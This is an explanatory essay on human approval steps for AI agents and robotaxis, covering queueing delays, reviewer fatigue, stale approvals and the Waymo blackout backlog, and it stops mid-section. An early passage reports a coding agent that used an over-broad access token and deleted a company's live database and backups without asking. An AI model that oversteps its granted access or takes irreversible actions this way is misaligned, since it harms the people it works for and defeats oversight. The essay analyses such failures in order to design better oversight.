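# Human approval in automated systems: waiting time, stale decisions and conflicting judgements

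## What a human approval step is and where it can fail

A human approval step is a point in an automated process at which the system may not act until a person has answered yes or no. Designers place these steps before actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as paying a refund, scrapping a vehicle or deleting records. The system that requests approval is an agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as an office assistant that sends email or the software that drives a robotaxi. The person it asks is the reviewer. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, use the wider term "human-in-the-loop checkpoint" for any point at which a running program pauses for a person's permission, clarification or other input; an approval step is a checkpoint at which the program pauses for permission.

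Suppose a developer at a booking software company asks a coding agent to find out why some customers appear twice. The agent concludes that 4,000 rows in the live database, the one customers are using, are duplicates and should be deleted. It has the access rights to delete them, but the company requires a person to approve any deletion from the live database, so the agent must ask first.

### From proposal to action

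The agent first writes the delete command. Before the command runs, the software around the agent checks it against a rule for which actions a person must review. The escalation rate is the share of an agent's proposed actions that goes to a reviewer. If the agent proposes 200 commands in a day and ten need review because they touch the live database, the rate is 5 per cent. The rule can be broad or specific. In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a page of documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, every order cancellation needs approval, while an email needs it only if the subject line mentions a refund. In Quarkus' *Human-in-the-Loop Pattern*, a programming tutorial about a fictional car-rental firm, an agent may dispose of a damaged car by itself unless the car is worth more than $15,000, in which case a person must approve.

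Suppose the software sends the request at 10:00. The request contains the command and, if it was designed carefully, the reasons for it. In the Quarkus tutorial, for example, the reviewer gets the car's condition, its estimated value, the proposed way to dispose of it and the agent's reasoning.

The request then joins a queue, because the reviewer is in a meeting or busy with other requests. How crowded the queue gets depends on utilisation, the rate at which requests arrive divided by the rate at which the reviewers can handle them. If twelve requests arrive an hour and the reviewer can handle twenty, utilisation is 0.6. While the request waits, the duplicates continue to cause harm, perhaps two confirmation emails or a double charge. The wait cost is the loss from leaving the decision unmade until a given time. A designer can set a timeout, the longest time the system will wait for an answer,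 and a default action, which the system takes if no answer arrives by then.

At 10:25 the reviewer opens the request, reads the command, looks at a few of the rows, and at 10:28 clicks "approve". Those three minutes are the review time. The approval latency, from the system's request at 10:00 to the arrival of the answer, is 28 minutes, and almost nine-tenths of it passed before anybody looked. How carefully the reviewer checks in those three minutes depends partly on how many requests came earlier in the day, since scrutiny tends to decline as requests pile up (approval fatigue).

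The deletion then runs on the database as it stands at 10:28, but the agent examined the database before 10:00. If a customer has made a booking under one of the supposed duplicates in the meantime, the reviewer's yes is a stale approval, meaning the facts that supported it no longer hold when the system carries out the action.

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database and its backups to a deletion that required no confirmation. According to its founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted both in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent had been working in a test environment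 when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it with an access token. The token was meant for a narrow purpose but gave much wider access. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and the most recent restore point was months old.

Most of this relies on Crane's account. If it is right, the approval check has to be in software that the agent cannot bypass, because the model may not follow an instruction to ask first. Techzine concludes that safety rules in prompts and configuration files do not work as enforceable controls. Checking one command also does little if the agent has a key that lets it reach the same database another way.

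### Consent, objection and later review

An approval step differs from looser forms of oversight in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. Under an approval step with no timeout, the 4,000 rows stay in place until somebody approves the deletion. A veto window is a fixed period after which the system acts unless a reviewer has objected. For example, the agent announces at 10:00 that it will delete the rows at 10:30, and does so if nobody objects. With review after the act, the agent deletes the rows at once and leaves a record, which somebody reads that afternoon. This is the quickest arrangement, but it protects the company only to the extent that somebody can still undo the deletion, which was limited at PocketOS.

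A timeout can make an approval step work like a veto window. If the default is to go ahead when time runs out, not responding has the same effect as approving, even if the reviewer was asleep.

These distinctions go back to work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. No machine could do this work alone at the time. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank offered levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. Their table of levels filled three pages. Later writers usually print a ten-line summary, and the version below follows the one in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with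 automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it up or does not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses before the act |
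| 6 | Acts once a limited time has passed | May veto within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Can review after the act |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | None |

Level 5 is the approval step and level 6 is the veto window. At level 7, the system always reports what it has done. Review after the act depends on this report, but level 7 does not require anyone to read it.

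According to Johnson and colleagues, the long 1978 table also broke an interaction into elements (requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, telling the person what happened) and used arrows to connect the person's part to the computer's. Approving an action was thus separate from selecting or starting it. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the description of level 6 has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", yet the table contains no stop function, which the person needs, as well as notice, to veto an action.

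Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they applied the levels to four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The coding agent looks different on that scheme, because it read the records, worked out that the rows were duplicates and picked deletion as the remedy by itself, and a person came in only at the end. The reviewer's approval therefore rests on material that the agent gathered and sorted. Johnson and colleagues make a closely related objection to ranking automation from low to high. If one party filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were, it is not obvious that the one who chooses holds the power.

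Johnson and colleagues also object that researchers went on to apply the 1978 table to whole teams of people and machines, although its title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". Deleting some rows is one such step, but no level number describes a day's work by five agents, each waiting on a different reviewer. The scale still seems adequate for saying when a person may intervene in one action.

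### Why keep a person in the loop

Sheridan's *Automation* broadly defines automation as what computers and machines do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently (in time, resources and labour) than people would do it directly. Companies buy automation for the same reason, and an approval step loses part of that gain. If the deletion takes nine seconds, as it did at PocketOS, and the approval takes 28 minutes, the wait for a person accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total time. Approval also limits volume, because a company can't copy a reviewer the way it can run ten copies of an agent overnight.

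Companies accept this partly because the reviewer may know things that the agent does not, for instance that two customers with the same name and address are father and son. Testing in advance cannot fully replace the reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list beforehand every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Some of those failures are damaging or irreversible, so somebody has to judge the action while the agent is running.

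Responsibility is a separate reason to require human approval. Mitchell and colleagues trace the human in the loop to several fields with different purposes. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises a grave act, and in machine learning, the person's corrections help to train the next model. A reviewer can authorise actions without preventing harm, and so might catch no errors in a year but still be the one who answers for the deletion.

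Law and expert opinion also add pressure for human oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes effective human oversight a main means of reducing risk. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

The purpose of an approval step should shape its design, though steps with different purposes can look the same from the outside. If the company wants the reviewer's knowledge, the reviewer needs time, the relevant facts, and a way to check them without relying on the agent. If it only wants a name on the record, a button is enough and costs much less.

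The tension is older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983) described designers who see human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system, yet still expect a human to take over when conditions become abnormal. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. The reviewer of a busy agent may instead have plenty to do, but nearly all of it is clicking "yes". Often the reviewer is also the user who set the task, so, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, the same person wants the job finished and has to judge whether each step is safe.

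### How agent software pauses

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers a function called "interrupt" in its LangGraph product, and gives database changes as one example of where to use it. The developer calls the function just before the change, such as a deletion. LangGraph then saves the state of the run under an identifier, passes the request to whatever application the reviewer uses, and waits indefinitely. When the reviewer answers, the application restarts the run under the same identifier and passes in true for approval or false for rejection. If the state is stored in a database, the run can resume even after the original process has ended, so the reviewer can answer a minute later or after a weekend.

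When a LangGraph run resumes after a pause for approval, it restarts from the beginning of the block of code that contains the pause (a "node"), so everything in that block before the pause happens again. If the block emails the customer and then asks for approval, the customer gets two emails. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such side effects after the pause, or to make sure that repeating them changes nothing.

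OpenAI's toolkit works similarly. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, the run halts and returns a list of pending requests. The application can save the state, collect decisions and resume, even if some requests are still open. A reviewer's decision normally covers one call, but the developer can apply it to every later call to the same tool in that run, including calls the reviewer has not seen. OpenAI also suggests storing a version marker with the saved state if approvals may take a while, because the models, prompts or tool definitions may change before the decision arrives.

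Other designs differ in what happens to the run during the wait. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes a protocol for connecting agents to user-facing applications, in which the run ends at the pause and the application starts a new one that carries the answer. The Quarkus tutorial keeps the original process waiting for up to five minutes, then treats no answer as a rejection. Its code does not withdraw the expired proposal, so a reviewer who clicks "approve" in the sixth minute leaves a record of approval for a disposal that the workflow has already treated as refused.

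### Where the step can fail

A pause of this kind, if it works and the agent cannot bypass it, ensures that the deletion does not run until somebody approves it, but not that the approval is timely or well judged. The approval may come late, after the duplicates have already caused a thousand customers to be charged twice. The reviewer may be careless because this is the sixtieth request of the morning and the other fifty-nine were fine. The approval may be out of date if the rows have changed since the agent read them. It may also conflict with other decisions, for example if three other agents have checked the rows and agree that they are not duplicates, or if a second reviewer has just approved another agent's request to move the same rows to a new table.

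## Approval latency: how queues of requests make systems wait

The deletion request in the example above took 28 minutes, but the reviewer worked on it for only three. The rest of an approval's latency can come from network transmission, queueing, and the time the reviewer takes to recall what the agent is for and what it was doing.

Transmission is usually the smallest part of approval latency. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay between a robotaxi and its remote staff of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Returning to context takes longer, perhaps a minute for someone busy with another task, and review time depends on the request. Neither grows much when other requests are waiting, but queueing time does, and near full load it makes up almost all of the latency.

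### One reviewer, one queue

Queueing theory has a standard formula for the simplest case:

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Time in system runs from a request's arrival to the end of its review, so it equals approval latency minus transmission time. The service rate is the number of requests per hour that the reviewer can handle when another is always waiting.

The formula assumes a single reviewer who is always available and handles requests in the order they arrive. It also assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, that none are withdrawn, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The arrival rate must be lower than the service rate, or the queue never reaches a steady state.

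Suppose the system holds L requests on average, including the one under review. A new request then arrives behind L others, on average, and stays in the system for L + 1 reviews, including its own. By Little's law, L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time in the system. Substituting that product for L and solving for the time gives the formula.

If a review takes two minutes on average, the service rate is 30 an hour, and the formula gives these results:

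| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean queueing time | Mean review time | Mean time in system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| 21 | 0.70 | 4.7 min | 2 min | 6.7 min |
| 27 | 0.90 | 18 min | 2 min | 20 min |
| 29.4 | 0.98 | 98 min | 2 min | 100 min |

The reviewer works at the same speed in every row. Even at half load, a request waits in the queue for two minutes on average, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches by chance. At 27 requests an hour, the reviewer has only six spare minutes an hour, so a bunch takes a long time to clear, and the next often arrives before the first has cleared.

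Small changes therefore have a large effect on latency near full load. Reducing arrivals from 29.4 requests an hour to 27, a drop of 8 per cent, cuts latency by four-fifths. At 27 an hour, making the average review twelve seconds shorter reduces the mean time in system from 20 minutes to about nine and a half. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue instead reduces it to two and a half minutes.

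A reviewer can't handle other requests while regaining the context for a decision, so reorientation reduces the number of requests they can review. If each two-minute review needs an extra minute of reorientation, the service rate drops from 30 requests an hour to 20. At 15 requests an hour, the mean time in the system then rises from four minutes to 12. At 27 an hour, the queue grows for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate.

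The formula is easy to misapply. In the deletion example, the company had twelve requests an hour and a reviewer who could handle twenty, so the formula gives a wait of 7.5 minutes. The actual wait was 28 minutes because the reviewer was in a meeting, and the formula assumes the reviewer is always available. The 100-minute figure is also a long-run average. If a reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue, the average wait would not get near 100 minutes in one working day.

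Requests also wait longer when review times vary more. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean queueing time at 27 requests an hour would be nine minutes instead of 18. A change that shortens reviews on average can therefore still lengthen the queue if it makes them more variable. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose tasks arrive at random and go either to a person or to an AI whose output a person then checks. Under some conditions in this model, the AI reduces the mean human time per task but increases the mean wait.

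AI can shorten the average time a person spends on each request and still lengthen the queue. Suppose, hypothetically, that 19 of every 20 AI outputs take half a minute to check and the twentieth takes 25 minutes to fix. The average falls to about 1.7 minutes, but at 15 requests an hour the mean queueing time rises from two minutes to about seven, because requests that arrive during a long fix must wait for it to finish. In the same model, AI can bring an overloaded workflow back within capacity only if enough of the tasks go through it, and if checking plus the expected rework from missed errors takes less human time than doing the task by hand.

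### When requests outrun the reviewer

Now suppose 60 requests arrive in one hour, while the same reviewer handles 30 an hour. At the end of that hour, about 30 requests are waiting, and a new request waits about an hour for its turn. If arrivals then fall back to 15 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 15 an hour and takes about two hours to clear, so the one-hour surge causes delays for about three hours in total.

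A daily average hides most of this delay. If 60 requests arrive in one hour and 15 in each of the other seven, the day's average is just under 21 requests an hour, and the formula gives a mean time in system of about six and a half minutes. But 90 of the day's 165 requests arrive while there is a backlog and wait half an hour on average.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes have very serious consequences, gives the general rule for backlogs. If the number of submissions admitted over any run of periods exceeds the number reviewers can handle in that time by at most B, the backlog never exceeds its starting size plus B. If the long-run average of admissions exceeds reviewers' capacity, the backlog and the delay grow without limit.

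*Flow-by-Flow* also covers demand that keeps growing while the reviewing staff does not. The backlog then stays bounded only if the share of submissions that reaches a reviewer shrinks as fast as demand grows. A company whose agents propose twice as many actions every year would have to halve that share every year or hire more reviewers. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for software that controls what agents may do, similarly notes that if demand persistently exceeds capacity, the backlog will grow however the queue is ordered, even if urgent requests go first. Sorting by deadline can also leave requests without an urgent label waiting indefinitely.

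### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers came at the same problem from the other end and asked how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich speak of interaction effort, which they say is in most cases directly related to time.)

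Their example is a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. It travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. The share of the user's time it takes up is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an office agent works for 18 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes to review, the fan-out is ten.

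Olsen and Goodrich proposed two ways to measure fan-out directly. An experimenter can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, which takes many trials. Or the experimenter can give the user more robots than anybody could manage, count at intervals how many are working acceptably, and average the counts. Interaction time is harder to observe because most of it is thinking, and a user looking at the screen could be thinking about the task or about something else. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) therefore measured fan-out and the time robots stayed active, and calculated the interaction effort from the equation.

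A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement because, as Olsen and Goodrich note, slowing the robot down also lengthens it. They cite an experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. With the more autonomous of two control schemes, the subjects completed many more arithmetic tasks and drove marginally better. The difference was statistically significant, though there were very few subjects. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort rises as one person takes on more robots, since there is more to remember about each.

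There is a more basic problem with the figure of ten. Ten agents that each need two minutes of every twenty would keep the reviewer busy all the time, and the formula works only if each request arrives just as the reviewer finishes the last. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected for this in a study of unmanned aircraft. Earlier simulations had put the number of aircraft one operator could control anywhere from one to twelve. Cummings and Mitchell argued that people solve complex problems one at a time, so simultaneous problems form a queue, and they added the wait to the equation:

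fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time here comes from the queue and from loss of situation awareness, when the operator hasn't noticed that an aircraft needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait while the operator thinks and gives commands as part of interaction time.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on a simulated mission against enemy air defences, in which an operator supervised four highly autonomous aircraft. The operator monitored progress, replanned when something unexpected happened and in some cases armed and fired the weapons by hand. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent, and loss of situation awareness accounted for most of the waiting. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator stepped in only by exception and little queueing was expected, the prediction fell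 by 36 per cent.

The correction changes the office example considerably. Suppose the ten agents send requests at random moments and stop while they wait. Queueing theory gives a mean wait of about four minutes, and with that wait the corrected equation predicts a fan-out of four. That is too low, because with only four agents the wait would be under a minute. The assumed and predicted numbers of agents match at about six. Cummings and Mitchell present their equation as an upper limit, not an accurate forecast, and six is best read as an upper limit too.

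Their percentages probably don't carry over directly to approval steps, because an agent that needs approval sends a request and the reviewer doesn't have to notice a slow drift off course. But a reviewer can still miss a notification for 25 minutes, with the same effect on the agent. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. At 70 per cent, the table gives a mean time in system of just under seven minutes for two-minute reviews. Both the waiting time and the drop in performance are reasons not to plan for reviewers to be much busier than that.

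### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits until somebody answers. Waymo describes these answers as advice that the car's software can reject, but a car waiting for one is in practice waiting for approval.

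Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the outage, that it had introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but their requests for checks spiked and created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, a timeline of the power outage on 30 January. Waymo had detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon but reported no notable trouble for the first hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and answers slowed down. Some cars remained stopped at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and increased its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed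 the next day, except where the power was still out.

News reports and official summaries of the December power outage in San Francisco differ on whether they count stalled Waymo cars or individual stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, also counts over 1,500 stalled vehicles. Both figures appear to come from Waymo's filing, which lists 1,593 stoppage events. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, an average of nearly two such stops per car. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more.

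Not all of these stops came from the approval queue. Waymo says the total also includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary traffic, and that without expert review of each stop nobody can be sure the car needed help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo's representative initially withheld the total as a trade secret at a conference with the regulator earlier in January. The filing doesn't give the number of confirmation requests or how long they took to answer, so an outsider can't calculate the utilisation that evening.

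The city's emergency staff faced a second queue when they tried to report blocked streets. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026 that her department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The Voice of San Francisco reported that one of those calls spent 53 minutes on hold, and that the mayor got through by contacting Waymo's executives himself. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests for remote assistance that had led to the blocked streets.

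SFCTA counted at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders moved at least two of them. From 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

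Supervisors at the hearing also asked about staffing. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Both figures date from 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout, and Waymo hasn't said how many assistants were working that evening. (KQED reports that the company *employs* 70, which would mean far fewer on any one shift.)

With about 43 cars per assistant, there may be plenty of assistants on a normal day. If an answer takes one minute, each assistant can keep up as long as the average car requests help no more than once every 43 minutes. A car crossing a blacked-out district can meet several dark signals in that time. It won't request help at every one, but the ratio depends on neglect time, the time a car can run without help, and that has shrunk for hundreds of cars at once.

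Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a similar conclusion two days after the outage. He told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" in which the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. The cars' software, he said, did not seem to have failed. He also thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

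Waymo said at the hearing that it did not immediately cancel trips and pause because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. It had also learned that the utility's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. Asked about staffing, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that the company analyses demand for assistance in detail and can increase the supply of assistants accordingly. He added that basing some of them in the Philippines had made no difference. He is probably right about location, given how small the network delay is. But the supply of assistants did not keep up with demand that evening, which is evidence against his claim about staffing.

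Koopman's complaint about timing is harder to judge. On Waymo's timeline the company reacted within an hour of the surge. Carroll told the supervisors that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately. An hour is also a long time in a queue that is already overloaded, as the surge example shows, and stationary cars cause congestion that can stop other cars. (Whether a car should be allowed to wait in a traffic lane at all is a separate matter, which Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, takes up.)

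The fix mainly reduces the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and tell its cars. Jain told the hearing that cars that come to a dark traffic light in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals so that it can respond sooner, which partly concedes Koopman's point. It said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but gave the supervisors no numbers.

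### Requests with a common cause

The blackout broke the assumption that requests arrive independently. When one car requested help with a dark signal, other cars were much more likely to be about to do the same. On an ordinary day, hundreds of cars have unrelated problems at different times, so a shared pool of assistants can handle them and average demand is a fair guide to staffing. It is a poor guide when a single event causes many cars to request help at once.

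Many office agents can send requests at once because a supplier changes a price, a password expires, or their overnight work is scheduled to finish at the same time. If thirty agents each send one request at nine, and each review takes two minutes, the last answer comes at ten and the average request takes 31 minutes to answer. If no other requests arrive all day, utilisation over eight hours is only 12.5 per cent, and the single-reviewer formula would give an average of a little over two minutes.

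Adding a reviewer also helps less when requests arrive together. In the earlier example with 27 independent requests an hour, a second reviewer cut the mean time in system from 20 minutes to two and a half. When 30 requests arrive at 9:00, a second reviewer brings the last answer forward only to 9:30. *ZeroGate* therefore recommends that capacity studies vary the burstiness of arrivals and the length of reviews as well as the average rate. The system it tested used an automated approver, so this recommendation is not a finding about human reviewers.

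Some organisations will want reserve staff anyway. Missy Cummings, co-author of the fan-out correction and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued after the blackout that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports. Reserve staff would be idle most of the year. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and monitoring measures such as the age of queued requests. Above that maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Pausing is the quickest of these for office agents, but a robotaxi carrying a passenger needs somewhere to stop before it can pause.

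If the thirty agents all send the same request, the reviewer can answer it once, in two minutes, and apply the answer to all of them. Waymo's regional marking does roughly this. It saves a great deal of time, but a wrong answer now reaches every agent, and somebody has to recognise that the requests share a cause. Waymo's fix detects power cuts. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road again, and the company paused its service in the city, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A fix for dark traffic lights would not have helped those cars, though they may have stopped for reasons unrelated to a queue.

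## Reviewer attention: why more requests can mean worse decisions

The queueing formulas count a request as handled once the reviewer has answered it, even if the reviewer didn't read it. A reviewer with thirty requests waiting can clear them in a minute by clicking "approve" thirty times. Latency would then be very low, but the approval step would provide no protection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes approval fatigue as a state in which people who have clicked through many requests stop paying "close attention to what they're approving". The term refers to a decline in one person's attention over a series of requests, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who was careless from the start.

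### Why a reviewer approves almost everything

Suppose the reviewer at the booking company approves 97 of 100 requests. Those 97 may all have been fine, or the reviewer may have missed problems because of tiredness, automation bias or lost skill. Automation bias is a tendency to accept what a system suggests even when it is wrong, and it can affect the first request of the morning as much as the hundredth. As for lost skill, someone who hasn't written a database query for two years can read a delete command attentively and still not notice that it covers too many rows.

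According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the program's permission prompts (the older engineering post gave 93). Anthropic infers that many users click by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. If 97 of 100 requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 97, as does one who refuses three at random, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100.

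Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The difference is consistent with inattention to individual requests but doesn't establish it. A user may reject a plan because they want something else built, while few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

A better test is to plant known errors among the requests and see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and call the planted items canaries. The pattern of catches should help to separate the explanations:

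| Why the reviewer approves nearly everything | What planted errors would show |
|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | The reviewer catches them early in a session, misses them later, and improves after a rest |
| Automation bias | The reviewer misses them from the start, but catches more when asked to record a view before seeing the agent's |
| Loss of skill | The reviewer misses them even when rested and working without the agent's suggestion |
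| Most requests are sound | The reviewer catches them all day |

The explanations can overlap, but their remedies differ, so it matters which one dominates. Among the measures that Mitchell and colleagues list, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks address fatigue. Having the reviewer commit to a view first addresses bias, and regular practice without the agent maintains skills, such as reading commands, that breaks can't restore.

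Reading time is weaker evidence of attention than planted errors, but it is easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. Reviews would also get shorter if a reviewer had learned to read commands faster. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, if the company flags reviews under ten seconds, a reviewer can leave the window open longer.

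### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculated how reviewer fatigue would affect safety, assuming that fatigue follows a simple rule. The calculation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous.

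An automatic guard then gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run without review. The others go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means a higher escalation rate.

The reviewer is a formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. At the 35th request the chance of a catch is 80 per cent, at the 50th it is 50 per cent, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20 per cent. A dangerous action gets through if the guard runs it without review or if the tired reviewer misses it. Turan tried different thresholds and looked for the one that let the least danger through:

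| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, escalating everything is therefore worse than escalating 64 per cent. But the reviewer is simulated and Turan assumed the decline, so the curve follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges.

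The result also depends on which actions the guard escalates. In this model even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so every extra review still does some good. If the guard escalated 64 per cent of the actions at random, and the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the session, the formula would give about 34 catches out of 83, compared with about 40 if everything were escalated. Sending fewer requests helps only if the guard holds back mostly safe actions, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer earlier in the session, when the reviewer is fresher.

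Some other assumptions also affect the level of the results. The simulated reviewer never makes mistakes when fresh and never recovers during the session. The simulation also counts an inattentive approval of any of the 52 actions that merely need approval as letting a dangerous action through, although a careful person would presumably approve some of them.

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues' *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). They built FALCON, a system that decides whether a classifier or a person should label each image. It bases the decision on the image and the number of images the person has already labelled, and keeps to a set budget of human labels.

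The person is simulated here too, with a more detailed curve in which accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped path towards a floor. In the test on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, sessions run to 200 pictures. The simulated person starts at 70 to 90 per cent accuracy, peaks at 80 to 100 per cent and declines towards a floor of 40 to 50 per cent. Only pictures sent to the person add to the workload, and the person recovers fully between sessions.

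FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods at every budget on all four image collections that Zhang and colleagues used. This isn't surprising, because the earlier methods assume that a person's accuracy stays the same, and the tests were designed so that it didn't. The result does support having a system count the requests a reviewer has already answered, if people tire in roughly the way the tests assumed. Zhang and colleagues base that pattern on research into mental fatigue, and also cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. That case is a warning, but a designer can't use it to work out where C lies for somebody approving database commands.

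### Experiments with people

Anthropic has published something closer to a measured curve. It hired 1,053 paid testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.)

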